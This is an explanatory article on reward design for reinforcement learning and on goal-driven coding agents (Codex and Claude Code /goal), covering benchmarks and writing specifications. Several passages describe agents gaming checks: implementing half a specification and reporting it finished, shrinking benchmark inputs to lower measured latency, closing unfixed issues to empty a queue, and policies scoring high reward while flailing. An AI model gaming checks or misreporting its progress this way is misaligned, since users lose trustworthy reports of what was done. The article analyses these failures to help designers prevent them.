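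The second problem was overfitting, which here means tuning a reward to one learning algorithm so that it works badly with others. The researchers took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, and retrained agents on all of their rewards using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, an agent trained on the discarded reward stayed fed for an average of 28 steps per training episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted reward.

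This test ignores the algorithm settings the participants had chosen, so the final rewards may have suited those settings well. But a larger experiment without human designers supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple algorithm learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

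Overfitting also makes it hard to compare algorithms, because a reward tuned on one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. But all of this evidence comes from one small grid, with a true measure known in advance, which real designers often don't have.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

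Driving has no agreed measure of success. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and found clear reward shaping in 13. Some rewards encouraged the car to stay in the middle of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes. Keeping to the lane is usually good driving, but these rewards discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

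Their most useful test takes two drives that everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the reward function ranks them that way too. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this can happen. If each stretch of progress earns 1 and a crash subtracts 1, four stretches and a crash add up to 3, while staying parked earns 0.

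Ranking the crash last isn't enough either, because the size of the penalty determines how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. If p is the chance of success, driving is as good as staying parked when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. A car that crashed on one trip in ten would score 4 on average, so this reward would send it out.

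Knox and colleagues converted the break-even point of each driving reward into kilometres per collision and compared it with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still break even. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

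Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an untrained learner never to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. Both methods keep the reward that defines the task separate from the help given to the learner.

All eight designers who described their process to the reviewers used trial and error. This may explain why the review found no spectacular failures, such as cars driving in circles to collect points. A designer who watches the agent will notice a failure like that and fix it, but a reward that tolerates too many crashes is harder to spot.

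### Letting a language model write the reward

Machines can also design reward functions by trial and error. Eureka, a method that Ma and colleagues published in 2024, has a language model write reward functions as computer code and revise them after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods, and records one iteration of Eureka in which the task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button.

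1. The language model received a description of the task and information about the simulator. It didn't see the reward function supplied with the simulator.
2. It wrote eight candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of parts such as reaching the button and pressing it. All eight passed basic checks, such as running without errors.
3. For each candidate, a standard algorithm trained a policy for a million steps.
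4. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in 0%.
5. Eureka kept the best reward and told the model how each part of it had changed during training. The model used this to write a revised version.

All eight rewards came from the same model and the same description, so the spread from 0% to 89% suggests how hard it is to judge a reward by reading it. Eureka avoids this problem by training a policy on every candidate reward and ranking the policies by the true measure of success. A reward that taught the arm to hover beside the button would score 0% and be rejected. The true measure is too sparse to guide an untrained policy step by step, but it works well for choosing between trained policies.

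A full search in BIRD takes a lot of computing time because it trains 40 policies. Someone also has to supply the measure of success, though some methods replace it with a model that rates the robot's performance from images.

Researchers have proposed many refinements to this loop, and BIRD's designers tested 30 of them on nine robot tasks by switching each one on in existing methods. Only four clearly helped:

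- judging a reward by the point in training at which the policy scored highest under that reward, instead of by the final policy
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its history.

Most of the other refinements, including several of the researchers' own ideas, had small or inconclusive effects. The researchers then made a few simple additions to one existing method, and two versions of the improved method ranked first and second in their overall comparison. The study covers only robot control and didn't vary the language models systematically, so other refinements may matter elsewhere.

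### High scores for strange movements

The same researchers checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two people, both authors of the paper, watched 257 clips and rated whether the robot had done the task. For most clips, they also rated whether it had done so naturally.

On simple arm tasks such as pressing a button, the raters' judgments of completion agreed well with the benchmark's scores (a correlation of 0.78). On two tasks for a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, the correlation was only 0.26. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many flailed their limbs. To check that the training algorithm wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards.

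The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose, so their ratings are weak evidence for fine distinctions. They also agreed much less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). But on the humanoid tasks, 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, which shows that the benchmark's reward can't distinguish walking from flailing forwards. Low scorers also moved strangely, so the result isn't evidence that optimizing for a high score made the movement worse. Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness.

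Strange movement can be dangerous. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Contact force is hard to see in a video, so a person or a model judging from images could easily miss it.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

So far, the learning algorithm has optimized the reward exactly as written. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind.

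In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well in a training environment with only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

Let v be the weights that Alice wrote for each type of terrain, and w the weights she really wants. Let φ(v) be the average number of steps on each type of terrain when a robot follows v in the training environment. Multiplying these numbers by the intended weights and adding up the results gives w·φ(v), which is how much Alice would like that behaviour. The method assumes that she is more likely to write rewards that lead to behaviour she likes:

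P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over every reward v′ she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about what she wants:

P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) × P(w),

where P(w) is what the robot believed before it saw her reward.

The training environment had no lava, so the number of steps on lava in φ(v) is zero whatever reward Alice wrote. The intended weight for lava is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on P(v | w). The robot can therefore learn something about grass from her reward, but nothing about lava.

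Suppose Alice's reward function gives −1 for a step on dirt and, because she left lava out, 0 for a step on lava. The robot assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 as the true reward for a step on lava.

| Route | Written reward | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps on dirt, 3 on lava | −2 | −32 | −2 | 28 |
| 8 steps on dirt | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does too, because the average for the first route is also −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long way round.

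In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than a literal one, even when it had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. It did less well when the reward relied on a classifier that knew only the familiar types of terrain and could mistake lava for the target. As the table shows, the method also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold too. The researchers suggest that it could ask the designer instead.

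The designers in these simulations weren't real people, but the Hungry Thirsty study gives the idea some support, because many participants wrote rewards that were right for the easy layouts and wrong for the harder ones. However, most people made the same mistake, and the formula above doesn't allow for systematic errors.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can also skip writing the reward and compare examples of behaviour. In the standard method, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, a person watches two clips and picks the better one. A model then learns a reward for each step. If its rewards add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

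exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 1, the prediction is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as likely as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy with a high learned reward. This suits the way people judge, because they can easily see that an agent which only drinks is doing badly, even if they would never guess that a reward of 0.3 is too much for a step beside the water.

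Comparisons can also measure how well a reward agrees with its designer. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, test a score that, leaving out ties, equals

(C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way and D is the number they rank differently. If they agree on 12 pairs out of 15, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. The score treats all disagreements alike, so preferring a crash to a parked car counts no more than misjudging two nearly equal drives.

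Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander so that it matched an expert's preferences. Everyone could see the total reward for each clip, and six of the 11 also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. These averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). The participants who saw the score also reported a lower mental workload, though they changed the weights almost as often as the others (44 times on average, compared with 50).

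The researchers then had a computer learn the weights from the expert's 148 comparisons. The agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with a training method based on the agreement score and 50% of the time with the standard method, a difference that could be due to chance. With the simulator's built-in reward, they landed on the pad 100% of the time. Comparisons can replace hand-tuning here, but 148 of them didn't produce a reward as good as the simulator's.

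Collecting clips can be expensive or dangerous, for example when the task is to set insulin doses. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids this by comparing imagined outcomes. One language model plays the stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and together they list what matters, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. The system then invents pairs of outcomes, asks which is better and learns how to weigh the items.

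They compared this with asking a language model to write the reward directly from the same description of the objective. For one insulin objective, agreement was only 0.21 when the model wrote the reward directly, even with a description based on the code of the true reward. Agreement rose to 0.84 when the model used the same description to judge pairs of outcomes. Direct writing did just as well on a simpler traffic objective, maximising average speed, and neither method did well on a traffic objective that also required safe distances.

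All the choices in these experiments came from a language model or the true reward. People might find the imagined outcomes harder to compare, especially since some may be physically impossible.

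## How coding agents work towards a goal stated in plain language

The user of a coding agent can type a request such as "add an option that outputs JSON" instead of writing a reward function or a logical formula. According to *Prompting*, a page of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, the software then calls the model, carries out the file edits and commands the model chooses, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels. Control then returns to the user, ending what programmers call a turn.

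One turn is enough for a small job. On a longer job, the user reads the result and types the next request, which is often just "keep going" or "now check the tests". Since 2025, toolmakers have tried to make these requests unnecessary, first by putting the requirements in a file and later by giving the agent a condition to meet before it returns control to the user.

### Putting the requirements in a file

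Amazon Web Services launched a preview of Kiro, a programming environment built around specification files, on 14 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). Swaminathan and Ilinca's *Kiro is generally available* also dates the preview to July, and Kiro's blog dates the full release to 17 November 2025. GitHub announced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit with a similar aim, on 2 September 2025.

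The makers of coding agents describe much the same problem. In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh point out that a long series of prompts leaves no record of the model's assumptions or the user's decisions, so nobody can tell whether the application meets its requirements. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes code that looks right but solves only part of the problem or misses the intent. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) warns that if a team doesn't decide in advance what it is building and why, the code becomes the specification.

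With both tools, the agent helps write the requirements, a technical design and a list of tasks, and the user can correct each before the agent writes any code. The task list is a procedure, but each task is a goal that the agent can reach in its own way.

SE-ML's guide *Specification-Driven Development* compares two ways of asking for a login feature. One is a single sentence describing a button that calls a particular service, shows a spinner and reports errors in a pop-up message. The other starts with the goal that users can begin logging in from any page. It then adds constraints, such as leaving the header's layout alone, and acceptance criteria, such as all existing tests passing. Colleagues can review the longer version, and agents can reuse it in later sessions. But even with an excellent specification, an agent can implement half of it and report that it has finished.

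### Running the agent again

The crudest remedy is to restart the agent. The Ralph loop, which the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described in 2025, is a short script that repeatedly sends the same prompt. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, explains that each run begins with an empty conversation and that the only memory is in files, such as a plan and the code itself. For example, the prompt might tell the agent to read the plan, do the first unfinished item and tick it off. Restarting stops old conversation from filling the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

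OpenAI built repetition into Codex with a /goal command, added in version 0.128.0. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reported the release on 30 April 2026 and called the command OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Anthropic added a /goal command to its agent, Claude Code, in version 2.1.139, released in the week of 11–15 May 2026. Unlike the Ralph loop, both commands normally continue the same conversation. Claude Code also has a /loop command, which, according to the engineer Addy Osmani, repeats a prompt at set intervals, while /goal continues until a condition is true.

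### What happens in a goal-driven run

Suppose the goal is for all the login tests to pass.

1. The software stores the goal with the conversation.
2. The agent works for one turn, using the text of the goal as its first prompt.
3. A model checks whether the condition holds.
4. If it doesn't, the agent starts another turn. If it does, or if the agent can't make progress, the run stops and control returns to the user.

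Codex stores a goal in a record rather than only adding it to the prompt. According to Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*, which is based on a reading of the program's source code, the record includes the goal's text, its status, any budget, and the time and tokens used so far (tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies measure use). This lets Codex resume the goal after a restart. The model can mark a goal complete, but only the user or the surrounding software can pause it, clear it or enforce its budget, since a model that could rewrite its own goal could always succeed.

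Codex starts another turn only when the goal is active and within budget, no other work is running, and the user hasn't typed anything new. If a continuation turn uses no tools, Codex doesn't start another automatically, because an agent that only talks about the work could use up the whole budget. Claude Code similarly stops after several turns without tool use, prints a warning and leaves the goal in place. Setting a goal doesn't give Claude Code any new permissions, so a run left overnight may stall until someone approves a command.

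A run can also end without success. When Codex reaches its token budget, it lets the current turn finish, which avoids leaving a change half made. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, Codex also tells the agent to start no substantial new work, summarise its progress, and list the remaining blockers and next steps. Codex then records the goal as limited by its budget rather than complete. *openJiuwen* (2026), a paper on another coding agent, also distinguishes reaching a limit from completing the goal. Each check returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and a separate rule stops the run if it reaches a limit on attempts, time or resources.

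Claude Code's documentation suggests limiting a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal's condition. The model that checks the condition also checks this clause. Read literally, the whole condition becomes true at turn 20 even if the tests still fail, so when Claude Code records a goal as achieved, the user may need to check whether the tests passed or the run only reached its turn limit.

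### Who decides that the goal is met

In Codex, the model that did the work also decides whether the work is finished. Before marking a goal complete, it has to compare the goal with evidence such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. If it is unsure, it can open a file or run a test again. But if it misunderstood the goal at the start, it will probably still misunderstand it when it checks the work. Osmani also warns that a model is far too lenient when judging its own code.

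Claude Code instead sends the condition and the conversation so far to a separate small model after each turn. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason:

- "Not yet met": the agent continues and uses the reason as guidance.
- "Met": Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible": Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator didn't write the code, so it isn't judging its own earlier decisions. But it can't run commands or read files, and it sees only what has appeared in the conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that the agent could satisfy "finish the project" just by saying the project is finished. "All login tests pass" works better because the agent has to run the tests, and their output appears in the conversation.

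Test output can still mislead the evaluator. If the tests pass in turn 5 and the agent edits another file in turn 6 without running them again, the latest results in the conversation are out of date. A verdict of "impossible" can also be wrong, because it may rest on the agent's mistaken explanation of why something can't work.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The model that did the work | A separate small model |
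| What the judge can use | The conversation, files and commands | The conversation only |
| How to limit a run | A token budget that the software tracks | A clause in the condition |
| What it can easily miss | Its own misreading of the goal | A change made after the last test run |

Macedo ranks checks on five levels. Level 1 is an exact check, such as whether a command exits without an error. Level 2 is a rule about the text, level 3 is delayed evidence from tests or real use, level 4 is a model's opinion, and level 5 is a person's approval. He warns against treating level 4 as if it were level 1, and recommends that if a model has to judge, it should not be the one that did the work.

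By that standard, Claude Code has the better design, but both commands leave the final decision to a model even when the goal is exact. Claude Code users can avoid this with a Stop hook, a setting that can run a script after every turn and use its result to determine whether the agent may stop. I think this is better whenever a script can check the condition, although the script is only as reliable as the tests it runs.

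Macedo also classified 50 loops from a public catalogue by their main check. Half used an exact check, a fifth used a rule and 22% used a model's judgment. Macedo didn't run the loops, so the figures don't show which checks work best. The sample may not be typical either, since people who publish their loops may be more careful than most.

### From "improve performance" to 120 milliseconds

OpenAI's guide to goals uses the example of a slow checkout in an online shop. The weak version of the goal is "improve performance". An agent could save one millisecond and stop, or carry on indefinitely, and either would fit the instruction.

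A better version asks for a p95 latency below 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark, with all correctness tests still passing. The p95 latency is the time within which 95% of requests finish, so if the benchmark simulates 1,000 checkouts, about 950 have to finish within 120 ms. An agent that cuts the p95 latency from 180 ms to 135 ms still has work to do, and so does one that reaches 110 ms but breaks a correctness test.

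OpenAI's fullest version contains six elements, each of which prevents a different failure.

| Element | In the checkout goal | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | p95 latency below 120 ms | The agent stops after any small improvement |
| Verification surface (the evidence of success) | The checkout benchmark | The agent reports that the code should now be faster without measuring it |
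| Constraints | Correctness tests still pass | The agent gains speed by skipping a necessary step, such as a stock check |
| Boundaries | Only the checkout service, the benchmark's test data and related tests | The agent changes another team's service |
| Iteration policy | After each attempt, record the change, the result and the next experiment | The agent repeats an idea that has already failed |
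| Blocked stop condition | If the benchmark can't run or no options remain, report the attempts, the evidence, the blocker and what input would help | The agent keeps spending money or declares success without proof |

The iteration policy matters more as a run gets longer. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, Codex replaces older material with a summary that may leave out a failed experiment from three hours earlier. A written log makes such an omission less likely to cause trouble.

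Even the fullest version of the goal has gaps. It lets the agent use the benchmark's test data and the related tests but doesn't say that it may only read them. An agent could therefore lower the measured latency by making the simulated shopping baskets smaller, without breaking any stated rule. The user could rule this out by adding that the benchmark and tests must not change, much as Anthropic suggests the constraint that "no other test file is modified". The goal also sets no limit for the slowest 5% of checkouts, so 50 of the 1,000 could take ten seconds each.

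A goal can also be too narrow. "Fix the failing checkout test" may exclude the cause if the fault is in another component the checkout depends on, while "improve the whole system" gives the agent nothing to check. OpenAI prefers a goal in between, such as making the whole set of checkout tests pass without changing how the public interface behaves.

Some goals can't be fully met. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user wanted Codex to reproduce a paper on neural networks for financial hedging, but an exact reproduction was impossible because the random seeds and trained networks had not been published. The user instead asked for the strongest reproduction the available material allowed, and for a report separating confirmed results from approximate and blocked ones. Codex could complete that goal honestly, whereas it would have had to give up or exaggerate if the goal had been "reproduce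 the paper".

### When the makers advise against a goal

OpenAI advises against using a goal for small jobs, such as changing one line, reviewing a little code or answering a single question. An ordinary prompt is enough for these. Macedo sees no reason to loop unless the result of one turn should change what the agent does next.

OpenAI also advises against goals without a clear end point, such as "make this better", and against using a goal to hide uncertainty. If a benchmark gives unreliable results, the user should state in advance how to handle them. When the user can't yet define success, OpenAI suggests starting with the /plan command, so that Codex can help shape the task before work begins.

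OpenAI and Anthropic give slightly different advice on long lists of work. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends a goal smaller than an open-ended backlog and warns against loose lists of unrelated tasks. Anthropic's examples of good goals include working through a backlog of labelled issues until the queue is empty. An empty queue is easy to check, but an agent can empty it by closing issues it hasn't fixed, so the condition should include evidence that each issue was fixed.

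### How often long runs succeed

*Follow a goal* describes /goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor" and reports that Codex can work independently for many hours. The best independent evidence on such runs, *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested coding agents on 112 large programming tasks drawn from university courses, open-source projects and research code. Each task has many parts, and later parts depend on earlier ones. Tests for a finished part continue to apply, so the benchmark records a regression if the agent later breaks that part.

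| Method | Tasks resolved | Regressions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | 24.11% | 0.36 |
| Codex goal mode | 20.59% | 0.34 |
| Claude Code goal mode | 17.65% | 0.13 |
| Ralph loop | 7.84% | 0.17 |

Dynamic workflows divide a job among several agents, each with a narrower view of it. The table doesn't establish whether Codex or Claude Code has the better goal mode. The percentages for the two goal modes and the Ralph loop don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 112, but they all do out of 102. If 102 is the right total, Codex resolved 21 tasks and Claude Code 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

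Another of their experiments isolates the effect of persistence more clearly. Claude Code with the Opus 4.7 model resolved 19 of the 112 tasks when it ran once, and 28 when an outer loop sent it back to the unfinished work. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the number rose from 16 to 24. Continuing helps but takes more computing, and even the best combination failed on three-quarters of the tasks.

Poor planning was part of the problem. The agents' plans left out many of the dependencies between parts. The agents also wrote far fewer tests than the original projects contained, which left earlier work with little protection against later edits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that limited feedback may have caused some regressions, since the benchmark didn't tell the agents which parts had passed.

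These tasks are much larger than speeding up one checkout, so a user with a narrow goal and a good test should expect a higher success rate. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the share of tasks resolved doesn't show how many failures came from an agent declaring success too early and how many from running out of time or money. Declaring success too early calls for a stricter check, while running out of time or money may need only a larger budget.

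## How much a written specification must say, and how missing intent is found

The instruction "Remove duplicates from this list" is ambiguous, even though it sounds complete. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer might keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this example to show how code can look right and still miss what the user meant. A language model will typically write a program for the first reading, and a user who wanted the second may not notice.

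Two lines of Python, equivalent to a pair that Lahiri gives, settle which reading is right:

```
for x in result: assert numbers.count(x) == 1
for x in numbers: assert x in result or numbers.count(x) > 1
```

The first line requires every number in the output to appear exactly once in the input. The second requires every number that appears exactly once in the input to be in the output. Together they form a postcondition, a condition that a program's output must meet. The output [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first line because the input contains two 2s.

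The postcondition still accepts [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither line restricts the order of the result or forbids repeats in it. One stricter line fixes both problems:

```
assert result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

But the right-hand side of this line is already a working program, so anyone who can write it doesn't need an AI model to write the code.

### When a specification turns into code

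Gabriella Gonzalez (2026), in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, argues that this happens generally. The post, on the blog *Haskell for all*, is a reply to people who expect engineers to write specifications and leave the programming to agents. Its main argument has four steps:

1. A coding agent can't read minds, so it can't reliably supply details that a document leaves out.
2. To get a working program reliably, the author therefore has to write the details down.
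3. A document with that much detail is code, or English that closely resembles code.
4. Writing the document therefore saves little or no work.

Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI invites users to have an agent build it from a specification in any programming language. The specification lists database fields, includes pseudocode for starting the program, and gives a formula for how long to wait after a failed attempt:

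delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), 300,000) milliseconds.

The program waits 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, then 40, up to a default limit of five minutes. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The Haskell version had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a sample task of creating an empty code repository. Gonzalez adds that YAML, a common data format, has an extremely detailed specification and its own test suite, yet most programs that read YAML still don't fully conform to it.

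This evidence for the first two steps is limited. The Symphony experiment was one attempt in one language with an agent from early 2026. The YAML example concerns a different problem, which is that a programmer can fail to follow even a complete specification. More detail wouldn't fix that, though a stricter check might.

The second step is also too strong, because some details don't matter to anyone. Most users of Symphony probably only need it to wait longer after each failure, and never more than a few minutes. Doubling the wait from 10 seconds does this, and so does tripling it from 5. If any such rule will do, the author can leave the choice to the agent. Similarly, the two-part goal of sorting is far shorter than a heapsort program and allows any method. Wayne, in *using formal methods*, writes that a high-level specification can be orders of magnitude smaller than the code.

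Programmers debated this point in a Lobsters thread on *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*. One wrote that asserting a property of a system is often easier than implementing it, and a supporter gave the example of primes, where checking a number is easier than generating one. Another objected that checking whether an algorithm always generates primes may be no easier than writing the algorithm. But that objection is about checking a property rather than stating it, and "every output is prime" is a short statement however long the proof takes.

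How much shorter a specification can be than the code depends on what the code consists of. A sorting program is mostly method, which the user doesn't care about, while a refund system is mostly decisions, such as who qualifies, for how long, and what happens if the customer has already returned half the order. Someone will care about each of these decisions, and the agent has to guess any that the specification leaves out. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, warns that a full formal specification of a chaotic real-world application is often much longer and harder to write than the application itself. Gonzalez's conclusion is much more convincing for programs like these than for sorting.

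Gonzalez also disputes that writing a specification ensures careful thought. A team that adopts specifications to deliver faster will tend to write them in a hurry, and Gonzalez thinks the Symphony document reads as if a model wrote it.

### What a model assumes without being told

A specification can also leave out whatever its reader will assume correctly. Someone asked to write a product description doesn't need to be told to use full sentences. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the right assumptions. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20.

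In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Models are worst at guessing these situational requirements, which a developer looking at a few sample outputs is also most likely to miss.

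A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may also stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

Stating every requirement can also cause problems, because models may neglect some when given many. In one experiment, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also neglected many that had no obvious conflict. An automated search for the best subset of requirements to include raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.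 These models are now old, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. A language model did most of the judging, although it agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time on a sample.

A prompt therefore needs to state the choices that matter to the user and that the model would otherwise get wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the other requirements too, so that developers notice when an update changes the model's assumptions. But this works only for requirements that somebody has thought of. A person who types "remove duplicates" may not realise that the instruction has a second reading.

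### From one example to a proof

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. These specifications range from single examples to complete descriptions of a program. The table lists Lahiri's four levels and adds property-based testing, which *The Specification Spectrum* recommends.

| Kind of specification | For "remove duplicates" | How a machine uses it |
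|---|---|---|
| Example test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on this list |
| Property-based test | The two-line postcondition | Runs the program on thousands of random lists |
| Code contract | The two-line postcondition | Checks it every time the program runs |
| Logical contract | For every list, a number is in the result exactly when it appears once in the list | Tries to prove it for all possible lists |
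| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialised notation | Generates the program from it |

Even a single example counts as a specification. The newsletter *Computer Things* gives the requirement that the maximum of [1, 3, 2] be 3, which any programmer can check their code against. This specification is very weak, because a program that always returns 3 meets it.

Checking a program against a specification more thoroughly doesn't make the specification require more. The middle three rows of the table contain the same condition, so even a proof covering every possible list would accept a program that returns [1, 1, 3, 4]. The sample property-based test in *The Specification Spectrum* has a similar gap, since it checks whether a sorting program's output is in order but not whether items are missing.

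The approach in the last row works best in narrow fields. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a language for describing data formats. A compiler then turns each description into a program that reads the format and is provably correct with respect to the description. The system has produced such programs for 20 standard formats. A person still has to make sure that each description matches the prose.

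### Testing the specification itself

A team can test a program against its specification, but it also needs a way to test the specification. Lahiri proposes measuring whether the specification is sound, meaning it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and whether it is complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. Both measures are needed because a useless specification can satisfy either one alone, by accepting every output (sound) or rejecting every output (complete).

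Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, shows how to estimate both from tests, before anyone has written the program. Let T be a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o. The specification is sound on T if it accepts o for input i in every test. To measure completeness, a tool changes each correct output into several wrong ones and computes

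completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried.

GPT-4 wrote one of the specifications in this study. The task was to find the elements that two arrays share, and the specification required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no duplicates. Human reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is 4 and 5 in either order.

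| Result | Every item in both arrays? | No repeats? | Specification accepts it? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [6] | No | Yes | No | No |
| [4] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| [ ] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The specification accepts an empty list because a list with no items can't contain a wrong one. A program that always returned an empty list could therefore be formally proved to meet it. Lahiri's tool, which tries up to five wrong outputs per test, found that the specification accepted [4] and [5]. It gave the specification a completeness score of 0.6, consistent with rejecting three out of five. The fix is to require an item to be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

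The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. But it found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for [1, 4, 9] it would accept 100 as well as 8.

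Both measures depend on the tests being correct. In at least three cases, a specification seemed to reject correct behaviour because someone had copied a test wrongly, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. If whoever wrote the tests misunderstood the user, a specification that repeats the misunderstanding can score perfectly. Completeness also depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. The tool changes a list by dropping an item or inserting a random number, so it would miss that the "remove duplicates" postcondition accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] unless it happened to insert a number already in the list.

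### Asking about tests on which programs disagree

Only the user knows which reading of a specification is right, so the easiest approach may be to ask. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that chooses what to ask by comparing programs.

1. The user describes a function in plain language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests.
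3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks whether the program should pass it.
5. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. If the user says no, it discards the programs that pass.
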